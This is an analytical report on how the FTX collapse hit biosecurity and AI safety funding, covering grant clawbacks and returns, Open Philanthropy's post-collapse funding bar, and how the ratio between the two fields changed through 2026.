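Voluntary returns and clawbacks are hard to tell apart, since a grantee who knows a demand may be coming has good reason to offer the money back first.

### Biosecurity grantees

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, lost an entire $5 million grant. Building a Stronger Future, the family foundation of Bankman-Fried and his brother Gabriel, had pledged the money in February 2022 for three years of reporting on Covid-19, biosecurity and preparedness for the next outbreak. ProPublica planned to hire a team including an editor, three reporters, a data reporter and an app developer (ProPublica, 2022). It had received $1.6 million when FTX failed, and it never received the rest. In December 2022 it promised to return the $1.6 million, and in November 2023 it reached an agreement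 with the FTX estate to do so.

ProPublica had already spent part of that $1.6 million on some staff and articles, according to *Before the FTX Collapse, SBF's Brother Invested Millions to Prevent a Pandemic*, Diamond's investigation for the Washington Post. It therefore probably had to repay that part from other income. It also said it would use other resources to continue the reporting, which a newsroom with one donor could not have done.

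Stanford University's Center for Innovation in Global Health received $1.5 million from the Future Fund for seed grants, small awards that let researchers try out ideas for preventing the next pandemic. *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* (Cheney, 2022) noted that Stanford took down its announcement of the gift after the collapse. Stanford later told reporters it would return everything it had received from the FTX Foundation and related companies, over $5.5 million given "largely for pandemic-related prevention and research", according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. That sum presumably includes the $1.5 million. The estate alleged that Bankman-Fried's father, a Stanford law professor, had steered the donations to the university. Stanford was already in talks with the estate's lawyers when it promised to return the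 money, so it was not acting on conscience alone.

1Day Sooner, which campaigns for pandemic preparedness and wider access to vaccines, received all the money the fund had promised but held off spending most of it after the collapse. It got $25,000 in May 2022 and $350,000 in August. By November it had spent the first payment, which had come from North Dimension, one of the companies in the FTX bankruptcy. A spokesman told Bloomberg that the group had not touched the $350,000 and had no immediate plans to, given the uncertainty. It is unclear whether that money later went back to the estate.

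It is also unclear how much of SecureBio's $1.2 million had arrived by November. The fund had awarded the money so that SecureBio could hire several key staff. If the fund had paid in full, SecureBio could make the hires but risked having to repay money it had already spent on salaries. If the fund had paid nothing, SecureBio had to find another donor or leave the posts empty. The collapse also ended Kevin Esvelt's two pending applications, which the fund's staff had favoured in June.

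Companies were in a different legal position because FTX got shares for its money. HelixNano was to use its $10 million for laboratory work and a first human trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, and Sherlock Biosciences was to use $2 million for diagnostic tests. If FTX had already paid, the companies had their money and the estate had shares it could sell. It is unclear how much FTX paid either company or what the estate did with any shares. Losing FTX's money would have mattered less to Sherlock, which had earlier received almost nine times as much from Open Philanthropy.

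Issuing shares did not fully protect a company from the estate. In July 2023 the estate sued to recover about $71.5 million that had passed from FTX and Alameda through the FTX Foundation and Latona, Bankman-Fried's life-sciences fund. The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M* (2023) dates the investments to between February and October 2022 and lists Lumen Bioscience, GreenLight Biosciences, Genetic Networks and 4J Therapeutics among the companies. CoinDesk's *FTX Seeks to Recover $71M From Its Philanthropic and Life Science Arms* (2023) also lists Platform Life Sciences, and reports that the estate's lawyers said the investments and donations served "Bankman-Fried's personal aggrandizement".

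None of those five companies is on the Future Fund's public lists. The sum is more than twice the $30 million that the fund had given to biosecurity by June, so FTX seems to have done much of its spending on biology outside the fund. It is harder to say how much of that spending was on biosecurity, since "life sciences" covers most of medicine. The estate had little reason to bring a similar suit over Anthropic, FTX's largest AI investment, because it sold those shares for far more than FTX had paid.

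At least one organisation on the fund's list of biosecurity grants had refused the money before the collapse. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, turned down $485,000 for work on bioweapon security and asked the fund to take the grant off its website. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after vetting the fund. Neither explained why. Ridge Barker, a lawyer, told Bloomberg it was unfair to expect the same caution of every charity, since Sequoia Capital and a large Canadian pension fund had investigated FTX with far greater resources and still invested.

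### AI safety grantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) said the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set the full amount aside until it could see how to return it responsibly, and said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got all their money back. In 2024 it returned the grant to the FTX estate, less its legal and administrative costs.

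ARC called this a "particularly straightforward decision" because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. One of them was Open Philanthropy, which reported making ARC a two-year grant of the same amount in November 2022. ARC added that the moral question was harder for organisations that had worse prospects of raising more money and had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

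The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, received over five times as much. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the centre in 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena ordering the centre to hand over details of the payments and any contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). A subpoena is a step towards a possible claim and does not itself require repayment. It is unclear whether the centre ever returned the money. The Future Fund's public lists from July 2022 contain no grant in the centre's name. The payments may have come later, or may include the staff-led AI grant of about $5 million that the fund never listed.

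| Recipient | Field | Money from FTX or the Bankman-Fried family | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | Biosecurity | $5M promised, $1.6M paid | Agreed to return the $1.6M |
| Stanford | Mostly biosecurity | Over $5.5M paid | Promised to return all of it |
| 1Day Sooner | Biosecurity | $375,000 paid | Spent $25,000 and left $350,000 untouched |
| SecureBio | Biosecurity | $1.2M promised | Unclear |
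| HelixNano | Biosecurity | $10M investment promised | Unclear |
| Sherlock Biosciences | Biosecurity | $2M investment promised | Unclear |
| Alignment Research Center | AI safety | $1.25M paid | Returned it in 2024, less costs |
| Center for AI Safety | AI safety | At least $6.5M paid | Estate sought records, repayment unclear |

In these cases, biosecurity recipients are known to have received roughly $7.5 million and AI safety recipients $7.8 million. But biosecurity recipients had agreed to return about $7.1 million, while in AI safety, ARC had agreed to return $1.25 million. Stanford accounts for most of that difference. It could afford to repay and had a strong reason to settle quickly because the father of FTX's founder was on its faculty.

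Many smaller recipients in AI safety were individuals. The fund's lists from July 2022 include $50,000 for six months of safety research, $37,500 for three months and $28,500 for a summer in Berkeley. Recipients usually spend grants like these on rent and food, so they may have nothing left to return. Many also owe tax on the money. A researcher who received $50,000, paid $12,000 in tax and lived on $30,000 would have $8,000 left. If the estate demanded the whole grant, the researcher would have to find another $42,000.

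Within days, people were arguing about whether grantees in that position should return anything. On 12 November Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told grantees that they had no moral duty to return money for work they had done or were still going to do. Those who could no longer do the work might return part of the grant once it was clear that the money would reach FTX's customers. Even then, he thought, they should keep enough to cover a month of looking for another job. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* argued for helping the money go back, and interpreted Yudkowsky's post as mainly about grants that people had already spent. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because ARC's reasoning was also easiest to apply to unspent money. One recipient with $6,000 left over concluded that she should either return it or give it to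 another charity.

Some objections to returning the money were practical. A grantee who wrote to the estate offering to repay might seem to admit owing the full amount, including the part that had gone on tax. Legal advice about a $15,000 grant could cost a large part of the grant, so some commenters urged small recipients to organise and negotiate together. Others pointed out that Wall Street firms were buying customers' claims cheaply, so returned money might enrich investors instead of victims. Some replied that customers who sold their claims got cash early, and could only get a decent price if buyers expected the estate to recover money.

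According to a summary from ABI, Reuters found in April 2023 that some university researchers had not received money the Future Fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

### The pandemic lobbying effort

The Bankman-Fried brothers also spent heavily on politics in the name of pandemic prevention. Gabriel, then a congressional aide, founded Guarding Against Pandemics in July 2020 with his brother's money. Its main aim was to get Congress to spend far more on preparing for outbreaks. The brothers sought $30 billion in the large spending bill Democrats tried to pass in 2021, but drafts of the bill offered far less, and it failed in the Senate. The brothers then turned to a ballot measure in California and to electing sympathetic members of Congress, according to a Puck article that Election Law Blog quoted.

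The California measure would have strengthened public health programmes and paid for testing to detect new viruses. Guarding Against Pandemics gave the campaign $12 million, and Moskovitz's philanthropy gave $9.5 million, or 44% of the $21.5 million total. The measure failed to qualify for the 2022 ballot, Puck reported, and its backers postponed it to 2024.

For the congressional races, Bankman-Fried used Protect Our Future, a political committee that promised to back Democrats who would be "champions for pandemic prevention". He supplied $27 million of the $28 million it had raised, according to a press report quoted on TaxProf Blog. Its best-known candidate was Carrick Flynn, a biosecurity researcher with no political experience who ran in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Diamond puts the spending on Flynn's behalf at over $11 million, and Puck at $12 million. Flynn received less than 19%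 of the vote in May 2022. That September, Bankman-Fried said he saw diminishing returns to this kind of spending.

Diamond counted at least $70 million that the brothers and their network spent on pandemic prevention after October 2021. The main items are $28 million from Protect Our Future, $12 million for the California measure, over $1 million on lobbying, more than $25 million in Future Fund commitments and the $5 million pledge to ProPublica. These add up to about $71 million if the committee's $28 million includes the money for Flynn's campaign, as seems likely. On that reading, about $41 million, nearly three-fifths, was political.

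Critics questioned how much of this spending had to do with pandemics. Protect Our Future worked only in Democratic primaries and often backed likely winners in safe seats, who did not always have the strongest record on pandemic policy. One critic argued that helping Democrats beat Republicans in the general election would have done more for President Biden's pandemic plan. Before the collapse, some people in Washington already suspected that Bankman-Fried was using the cause to win favour and influence cryptocurrency regulation. A pandemic adviser to the family told Diamond they were certain that Gabriel's concern was genuine but unsure about Sam's. The Intercept (2022) reported in August that Bankman-Fried was courting Democrats while another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, was building ties with Republicans.

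The effort ended within days of the bankruptcy. Gabriel resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics, and an interim director said the group's future was uncertain. A communications firm that had been promoting the group in Washington abruptly stopped work. The group's $3.3 million townhouse on Capitol Hill came off the market after the estate alleged that it was bought with FTX customers' money, according to American Bankruptcy Institute's *Property Linked to FTX Customer Funds Pulled From Market*. PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* reported that the estate began a legal effort in February 2023 to recover tens of millions of dollars in political donations.

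By the time FTX collapsed, the brothers had failed to get the money they sought from Congress, missed the 2022 ballot in California and lost the Oregon race. They had no major policy success for the collapse to undo, but it took away the budget for another attempt.

### Damage by association

Moskovitz was by far the largest donor left to either field. He wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that "either is bad", according to Fortune (2022).

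Tim Ogden, who chaired GiveWell's board, was more worried about pandemic work. He told Cheney that people who mocked longtermism because of FTX might also dismiss pandemic preparedness, since longtermists supported it, and that this could eventually hurt vaccine delivery. Charlie Bresler, co-founder of the charity evaluator The Life You Can Save, expected the scandal to hurt effective altruism's image for a while without harming causes such as poverty, animal welfare or public health in poor countries. Ogden's prediction depends on several steps, and neither he nor Cheney gave an example of a vaccine programme that had lost support. There was better evidence for the narrower worry that pandemic advocates would lose access to politicians, as Diamond found that lawmakers who had welcomed Bankman-Fried's money were already distancing themselves from him.

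After the collapse, Bankman-Fried's name also made it easier for existing critics to attack the biosecurity work he had funded. The virologist Angela Rasmussen accused Bankman-Fried and his brother of using "improving biosecurity" as code for attacking legitimate research on viruses, and said that some of their grants had gone to dubious companies. Her criticism is partly a disagreement over policy, because many people in biosecurity want tighter limits on experiments that could make viruses more dangerous.

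The estate's lawsuits caused more embarrassment. Fortune (2023) reported that a July 2023 filing described a memo between Gabriel Bankman-Fried and an FTX Foundation officer about buying an island nation and building a bunker there to "ensure that most EAs" survived an event that killed at least half of humanity. The Future Fund's public lists had shown almost no spending on shelters, but a bunker for members of the movement was easier to remember than grants for DNA screening or better masks.

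### Which field was hit harder

An organisation's exposure to a funder is the share of its expected income that comes from that funder. Suppose an institute expects $2 million next year, including $1 million from FTX, so its exposure is 50%. By the time FTX fails, the institute has received $400,000 of the money and spent $100,000. It loses the $600,000 that FTX has not paid. If it also returns the unspent $300,000, it loses $900,000 in total, or 45% of its expected income. If the estate also recovers the $100,000 already spent, the institute loses the full 50%, plus lawyers' fees. If FTX had paid everything before it failed and the estate never asked for it back, the institute would have lost nothing that year.

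The same calculation gives a rough figure for each field, using Open Philanthropy's trend-line values for 2021 ($29 million for biosecurity and $59 million for AI safety) as an estimate of other income. The last row adds the brothers' political spending and counts Moskovitz's $9.5 million for California as other income.

| What counts as FTX money | Biosecurity exposure | AI safety exposure |
|---|---|---|
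| Future Fund grants and investments by June 2022 | 51% | 25% |
| The same, without five known biosecurity investments | 31% | 25% |
| Diamond's $70M for pandemic prevention, including politics | 65% | 25% |

Biosecurity is more exposed in every row, but the gap nearly disappears when company investments are excluded. The AI figure is probably too low for November. If the later press count is right and the fund had given AI safety $30 million by then, AI's exposure rises to about 34%. That is slightly above biosecurity's 31% without the investments, although the biosecurity figure runs only through June. Counting other donors would lower both percentages, probably AI's by a little more.

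Grantees' losses also depended on how much the fund had already paid. If the $90 million in unpaid promises followed the June division between causes, about $20 million was for biosecurity and $14 million for AI safety. Those sums equal about 70% of a year of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants and 23% of a year of its AI grants. For the two fields to have lost equally in proportion to their size, the unpaid AI promises would have had to be about twice the biosecurity ones. That is possible, because the fund relied more on regrantors after June, and regrantors strongly favoured AI. But staff could pay a small grant to one person quickly, while they might pay a large biosecurity award in stages, so more of the biosecurity money was probably still unpaid.

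Large projects are also harder to rescue. Another donor can replace three months of a researcher's salary with one small grant, but half the budget for a vaccine trial may not pay for a useful trial. Some biosecurity grantees were better protected because they worked at universities, which can often keep a project going for a while with other money. The Future Fund had awarded $1.55 million to a Boston University laboratory for work on antibodies and $500,000 to a Virginia Tech researcher for protective materials. Political work lacked this protection. Bankman-Fried supplied about 96% of Protect Our Future's money, and no other donor had a reason to take over a committee so closely tied to him. The California measure was an exception because Moskovitz was already paying for nearly half of it.

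In AI safety the losses fell on more people, because regrantors had made many small grants to individuals. An independent researcher who lived on one of these grants depended entirely on FTX money, far more than the field as a whole did. Many of the grants on the July list were short enough to have ended by early 2023, so those researchers may have received all their money but had nobody who could renew the grant. Regrantors also had most of their budget left in June, and AI would probably have received far more of it than biosecurity. The $90 million excludes this remaining budget because it hadn't been promised to anyone in particular, but researchers had reason to expect some of it.

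Biosecurity probably lost more than AI safety in proportion to its size, mainly because it had fewer donors and depended on a few large projects and campaigns. The case for this is strongest if the losses include political spending and company investments. Without them, the two fields may have lost about equally.

The available evidence also over-represents organisations that survived the collapse. ARC and ProPublica could publish updates about returning their grants because they still had staff, websites and other donors. A researcher who left the field, or a small group that closed, had little reason to announce it. Bloomberg tried to contact each of the roughly 200 recipients on the fund's website, but many declined an interview or did not reply, and the list was out of date. Diamond found that many people who had worked with the brothers would not speak publicly because they feared FTX's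 customers would try to recover the donations. The worst losses may therefore be among the least documented, and small AI grantees would be especially easy to miss.

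## How Open Philanthropy and other funders responded, 2022 to 2023

Open Philanthropy was the only funder large enough to replace most of the money FTX's grantees had lost. It had taken no money from FTX and had not invested in it, but the collapse still changed its grantmaking because both funders had been paying for the same kinds of work.

### Why the bar rose

A funder with a fixed budget pays for the best proposals it receives until the money runs out. Suppose it has $100 million a year and receives $150 million of reasonable proposals, while a second funder supports another $60 million of projects. The first funder can pay for two-thirds of the proposals it receives. If the second funder disappears and its projects apply to the first, the same $100 million covers less than half of the proposals, so the funding bar rises even though the projects are no worse.

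Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell by roughly half in 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value. The assets later regained about half of that loss, according to Open Philanthropy's review of 2023. Because of the fall, global health programmes had to meet a higher bar for funding. AI safety and biosecurity projects also had to compete with the extra applicants.

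FTX had earlier lowered Open Philanthropy's bar for making grants. Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, when FTX was making huge commitments and money seemed plentiful. After FTX collapsed, the grant would no longer have met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the building.

Some readers of Open Philanthropy's first statement on the collapse disagreed that it should become more selective, and wanted it to spend much more for a year or so. They argued that each extra dollar should now achieve unusually much, because the people, ideas and vetting behind the projects that had lost FTX funding were still there. They also argued that a funder that expects its funding bar to fall again later should lower it now, since otherwise it will reject better projects than some it soon accepts. Others replied that FTX's approval did not prove a project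 was good, and that a three-month exit grant would be kinder than funding a weak project for years. Both sides accepted that the bar should rise somewhat after so large a loss.

### The pause and the call for applications

In November 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who still led Open Philanthropy's longtermist work, announced that the organization was pausing most new longtermist funding commitments. The pause covered AI risk, biosecurity and community building, and he hoped to end it within about a month. He made exceptions for urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet the new funding bar, especially small ones. Open Philanthropy also honored its existing commitments and kept funding core grantees where a gap would have badly disrupted them.

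Substantial funding continued under the exceptions to the pause. Open Philanthropy dated about $10.9 million of AI grants to November 2022, including $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety, which FTX had also funded. It dated only $1.3 million of AI grants to December. Some of the November grants were probably decided before the pause, so the December figure better indicates its effect. Community-building grants dated to December, by contrast, included $11.4 million for Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

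Open Philanthropy also invited applications from grantees in biosecurity, AI risk or longtermist community building whom the collapse had hurt. They could apply if they had never received their money, wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors, or had suffered in some other way. They had to meet the same rising standard as everyone else, although the staff promised to give some weight to stability and continuity. Open Philanthropy asked for old application materials instead of new writing and prioritized urgent cases with strong prospects.

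One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might cost little and spare people months of worry. A staff member said Open Philanthropy did not expect to. Another reader explained that a guarantee could backfire, because an estate has little reason to sue a graduate student who cannot pay, but much more reason if a rich foundation would pay on the student's behalf.

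It is unclear how much Open Philanthropy paid out in total through the call, or how it divided the money between AI safety and biosecurity. It recorded $753,162 for individual FTX grantees who needed help changing careers. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 million the Future Fund left unpaid, but the figure excludes grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy listed separately.

### The new bar and its arithmetic

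The pause ended around the start of 2023. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published on 30 January, Karnofsky (2023) described how Open Philanthropy had set its new funding bar. Each team lead ranked nearly all the grants their team had made over the previous 18 months. The basic test was which of two grants they would choose if they could make only one. Leads sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately to allow for diminishing returns.

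Karnofsky merged the lists into one master ranking, which also included some grants by FTX-linked funders. He and his colleagues divided the ranking into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants could go ahead under some conditions, such as taking little time to investigate.

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist dollars over those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would still have qualified, but he expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise. If he was right on both counts, Open Philanthropy could redirect at least $45 million of every $100 million it had been giving to stronger proposals, including those that FTX would once have funded.

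Karnofsky had seen several attempts to set the bar by estimating the value per dollar of present and future grants, and didn't trust any of them enough to override his informal judgement. He started from a sustainable budget instead, by asking how much yearly spending would use up the longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years.

The arithmetic is that of a mortgage. If capital C earns a real return r, and the funder pays out the same sum at the end of every year, the sum that exhausts the capital in n years is

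C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

With $1 billion and a 5% annual return, the funder can spend about $80 million a year for 20 years, or 8% of the initial capital. In the first year the capital grows to $1.05 billion, and paying out $80 million leaves $970 million. The return then shrinks along with the balance. About $620 million is left after ten years and nothing after twenty. Over 50 years, the funder could spend about $55 million a year, or 5.5%. At $50 million a year, spending equals the return and the capital lasts indefinitely.

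Open Philanthropy set its funding bar so that spending could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace. That implies starting at about 4% of capital. Since this is less than the capital would earn, the longtermist fund would have kept growing at first. Karnofsky wanted room to expand because he thought good giving opportunities would probably grow faster than the money for a few years.

Uncertainty about the amount of capital affected the budget more than uncertainty about the time horizon. Karnofsky assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30% to 50% of the capital available to Open Philanthropy. Going from 30% to 50% raises the budget by two-thirds, while shortening the plan from 50 years to 20 raises it by less than half.

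### Who set the exchange rate between the causes

The team leads' rankings could not determine how much went to AI safety and how much to biosecurity, because each lead ranked only their own cause's grants. For example, if each lead ranks three grants of equal size and the budget covers three in total, the two lists can be merged in 20 ways without changing either lead's order. Depending on the merger, the funded grants could all be for AI safety, all for biosecurity, or a mix.

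Karnofsky wrote that his merged ranking mostly deferred to the leads but included his own judgement. The leads may have helped him compare causes by estimating how much each grant reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe, but their instructions were vague and their estimates rough. So Karnofsky's opinion about the relative size of the two risks probably mattered a great deal.

By then he had been preparing for over a year to hand over his job, and five weeks after the announcement he went on leave to work on AI safety himself. He is unlikely to have undervalued AI when he merged the lists, but his account doesn't show whether he favoured it, or by how much.

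His choices could also outlast his involvement, because Open Philanthropy used example grants to define its funding bar. Staff had to ask whether a new proposal was at least as good as specific grants near the bottom of tier 4. A biosecurity investigator would naturally compare it with the biosecurity grants there. If the merger had ranked those grants too low, the investigator would keep rejecting good biosecurity proposals without ever comparing one with an AI grant.

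Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers or say what share of each cause's grants had passed. Several readers asked for the full list, and people from two grantees, Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, volunteered to have their own tiers made public. Others warned that readers would judge a whole organisation by the verdict on one grant. One reader counted about 142 grants over the period and thought that asking every grantee for permission would take a lot of senior staff time.

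Secrecy was particularly harmful to biosecurity. A commenter connected with Charity Entrepreneurship said its researchers could judge what a global health project needed to achieve to win funding, but found this much harder in biosecurity. That made them more hesitant to start biosecurity organisations and put off potential founders. AI safety had the same problem, but new groups there had more funders to turn to.

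### Whether the reset moved Open Philanthropy's ratio

Open Philanthropy's listed AI grants for 2022 total about $72 million, nearly all from before the pause. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI grants for 2023 at about $46 million. Its AI funding therefore fell by more than a third in the first year under the new bar.

The total fell in 2023 only because 2022 included two Open Philanthropy entries: $14.5 million to a group of projects on making deep learning systems safe, and $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI. Without them, the 2022 total would be about $44.5 million, slightly less than in 2023. Funding for community building also fell by about a third in 2023, after tripling in 2022.

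Biosecurity's yearly totals are harder to establish. Extending the 2015 to 2021 trend line gives estimates of about $34 million for 2022 and $38 million for 2023. A second estimate uses the all-time total, which Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* puts at more than $260 million across over 140 grants. Subtracting the roughly $100 million given before 2022 leaves about $160 million, or $40 million a year if it covers 2022 to 2025.

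The largest doubt is about a $24 million grant in March 2022 to the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation. Good Ventures lists the grant under both scientific research and biosecurity, but it was for general support, so much of it probably paid for biology unrelated to pandemics. The table shows how the ratio changes if the whole grant is counted as biosecurity.

| Biosecurity estimate | Biosecurity 2022 ($M) | Biosecurity 2023 ($M) | AI-to-biosecurity ratio 2022 | AI-to-biosecurity ratio 2023 |
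|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend continues | 34 | 38 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| The same, plus the Arc Institute | 58 | 38 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average implied by the all-time total | 40 | 40 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

None of these estimates shows that the reset moved money towards AI. The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding would have risen in 2023 only if biosecurity funding fell by more than AI's 36%. The estimates don't rule this out, because they are smoothed and would not show a single bad year. Open Philanthropy's *Scholarship (Various)* lists $2.4 million for biosecurity scholarships in 2022 and only $350,000 in 2023. But scholarships were a small part of the biosecurity budget, and funders often pay for several years of study at once.

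Given these amounts, the published pass rates reveal little about AI safety or biosecurity individually. AI and community building each received about $72 million in 2022, and biosecurity received perhaps $40 million. If 40% of the combined total reached tier 4, that could include all of the biosecurity money and only 23% of the rest, or none of the biosecurity money and about half of the rest.

### New leaders and a plan to double spending

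Karnofsky's leave began on 8 March 2023. Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy had been discussing how to run without Karnofsky since 2018, so his departure was not a reaction to FTX. Berger ran the organisation alone during the leave, and the board made him sole chief executive when Karnofsky decided to stay in AI safety. Howie Lempel, an early employee returning after seven years, became interim head of the longtermist portfolio. Open Philanthropy renamed that portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", reasoning that AI and pandemics could also kill many people alive today.

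The person who had compared the two causes most directly left within months, and his successor as chief executive had started out more doubtful about AI. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, would now have a say in some decisions that staff had recently made alone. Their involvement could have shifted the balance between AI safety and biosecurity in either direction.

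The new leaders' main decision was how large the portfolio should be. A review that began in late 2022 recommended keeping the higher bar and roughly doubling spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if staff could find enough good grants. Open Philanthropy estimated that the pool of grants above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, a rate that would double it in about 21 months, but there were early signs that growth was slowing.

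A funder that applies a single bar to every field gives more to whichever field produces good proposals faster. Suppose AI and biosecurity each have $40 million of proposals above the bar, and that amount grows by 50% a year in AI and 10% a year in biosecurity. After two years, AI has $90 million and biosecurity about $48 million. A funder that funds everything above the bar would then give AI nearly twice as much, even if no one had changed their mind about the risks. Karnofsky had named AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as an example of a growing community that was pushing the bar up.

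Open Philanthropy said that its catastrophic-risk grantmaking had not yet increased much in 2023 and that the expansion that year was mainly in staff. It admitted that it had hired too slowly for this work. Its AI team invited proposals for measuring what AI agents can do and for studying the effects of language models, and these calls led directly to grants. Its biosecurity team asked for information about far-UVC light, a request that might lead to grants later.

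### Who else filled the gap

Jaan Tallinn did more than anyone else to replace FTX's money for AI safety. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI projects about $30 million in 2023, including grants from Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that he mostly funded. That nearly matched the Future Fund's AI safety grants between February and August 2022, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates at $32 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had averaged less than $6 million a year for AI before 2023, so at least $24 million of its spending that year was new. This money may not have reached the same people as the Future Fund's, because the typical AI grant was $100,000, too large for someone who needed only three months' rent.

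The Long-Term Future Fund was better suited to those people, but it ran short of money. It gave $6.7 million in 2023, about two-thirds of it to AI. By late August it had more strong applications than it could fund and was asking the public for donations. A fund manager guessed that $100 donated then would do as much good as $140 donated three months later, because large donors tend to give at the end of the year. One donor suggested funding researchers for half their grant period and paying the rest once more money arrived. Managers objected that people on three-month grants would spend much of the time looking for their next job. Another manager wrote that the fund would have to think seriously about shrinking or closing if donations stayed at around $100,000 a month.

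Part of the trouble came from an effort to make the fund more independent of Open Philanthropy, which supplied $3.1 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy planned to give less in future and offered to add $2 for every $1 from other donors in the meantime. The value of this offer depends on how Open Philanthropy would otherwise use the $2. If that use would do 90% as much good as giving the money to the fund, a donor's $1 does only as much good as $1.20 would without the match, but if it would do 10% as much good, the donor's $1 is worth $2.80.

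Several smaller funders appeared in 2023. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) lists five. Four of them were committing a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, though it was unclear how much of this was additional. None of the five specialised in biosecurity. Two focused on AI, two on longtermist projects in general, and one on supporting charities that help other charities.

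Other help was small or came from organisations with problems of their own. Nonlinear, which supports work on AI risk, set up an emergency fund for stranded FTX grantees. A reader of the *Overview* put Nonlinear and its network of donors at about $1 million for 2024, so it could support individuals for a few months but not replace an institute's budget. Longview Philanthropy might have replaced more of the lost funding, but it had been one of the Future Fund's largest grantees.

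AI safety also attracted money from governments and companies, because ChatGPT had brought the subject to public attention within weeks of the FTX collapse. The UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023. A forum of leading AI companies announced a $10 million safety fund in October, and OpenAI offered another $10 million in research grants in December. Not all of this money was a good substitute for the lost FTX funding, since the government had wider aims than preventing catastrophe and researchers who depend on AI companies may find it harder to criticise them.

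Biosecurity groups that had lost FTX grants found less new money they could use. The Long-Term Future Fund spent only about $2.4 million on everything other than AI in 2023. New grantmakers such as Sentinel Bio, which specialises in biosecurity, offered some hope of a broader donor base, but it is unclear how much they gave that year. The Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations had joined Open Philanthropy's science team in an initiative to find antiviral drugs for future pandemics, which helped drug researchers but not policy groups that had lost their FTX funding.

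These other donors probably affected the balance between the fields more than Open Philanthropy's reset did. In 2022, Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $110 million to AI safety and $64 million to biosecurity, a ratio of 1.7. These figures use the trend-line estimate and count FTX's promises as if FTX had paid them. In 2023, with FTX gone, the other two gave about $76 million to AI safety and roughly $38 million to biosecurity, a ratio of 2. A few million dollars of unrecorded biosecurity grants would remove most of the difference between the two ratios. Counting the Arc Institute would widen it by lowering the 2022 ratio to about 1.25. Without Tallinn's $30 million, the 2023 ratio would have been 1.2.

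## How the split developed from 2024 to 2026

By the available estimates, Open Philanthropy gave only slightly more to AI safety than to biosecurity in 2023. In 2024, it gave more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity. The newer figures come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a September post by Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, who has led grantmaking in both fields since early 2025.

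### Both budgets doubled and the ratio barely moved

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168M | $351M | over $1B (projection for the full year) |
| Technical AI safety research alone | $46M | $157M | – |
| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | over $150M (by September) |
| AI-to-biosecurity ratio | 5.6 | 5.4 | – |
| The same, technical research only | 1.5 | 2.4 | – |

The first row covers technical safety research, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field). The figures for technical research alone come from Berger's March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving.

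Both budgets slightly more than doubled in 2025. The ratio of AI safety to biosecurity funding fell from 5.6 to 5.4, a change too small to mean anything. It would have stayed at 5.6 if biosecurity had received $2.3 million less, which is the size of one ordinary grant.

The 2026 figures don't give a ratio comparable with the earlier two, because the AI figure is a projection for twelve months and the biosecurity figure stops in September. Dividing them gives 6.7, an apparent swing towards AI that would shrink with every biosecurity grant made in the rest of the year. If AI funding totals exactly $1 billion, biosecurity needs about $185 million to match the 2025 ratio, only $35 million more than it had in September. If biosecurity grants continued at the average pace of the first eight months, they would reach $225 million, and the ratio would fall to about 4.4. But neither budget grows at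 an even pace. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The overall ratio stayed steady, but the mix of funding within AI changed. Funding for technical research more than tripled in 2025, while the rest of the AI total grew by about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million. Technical AI safety funding therefore grew faster than biosecurity funding that year.

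### How much of the jump after 2023 was real

The ratio of AI safety funding to biosecurity funding changed more before 2025, rising from about 1.2 in 2023 to 5.6 in 2024. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024, no more than in the preceding years, so nearly all of the rise came from growth in AI safety funding.

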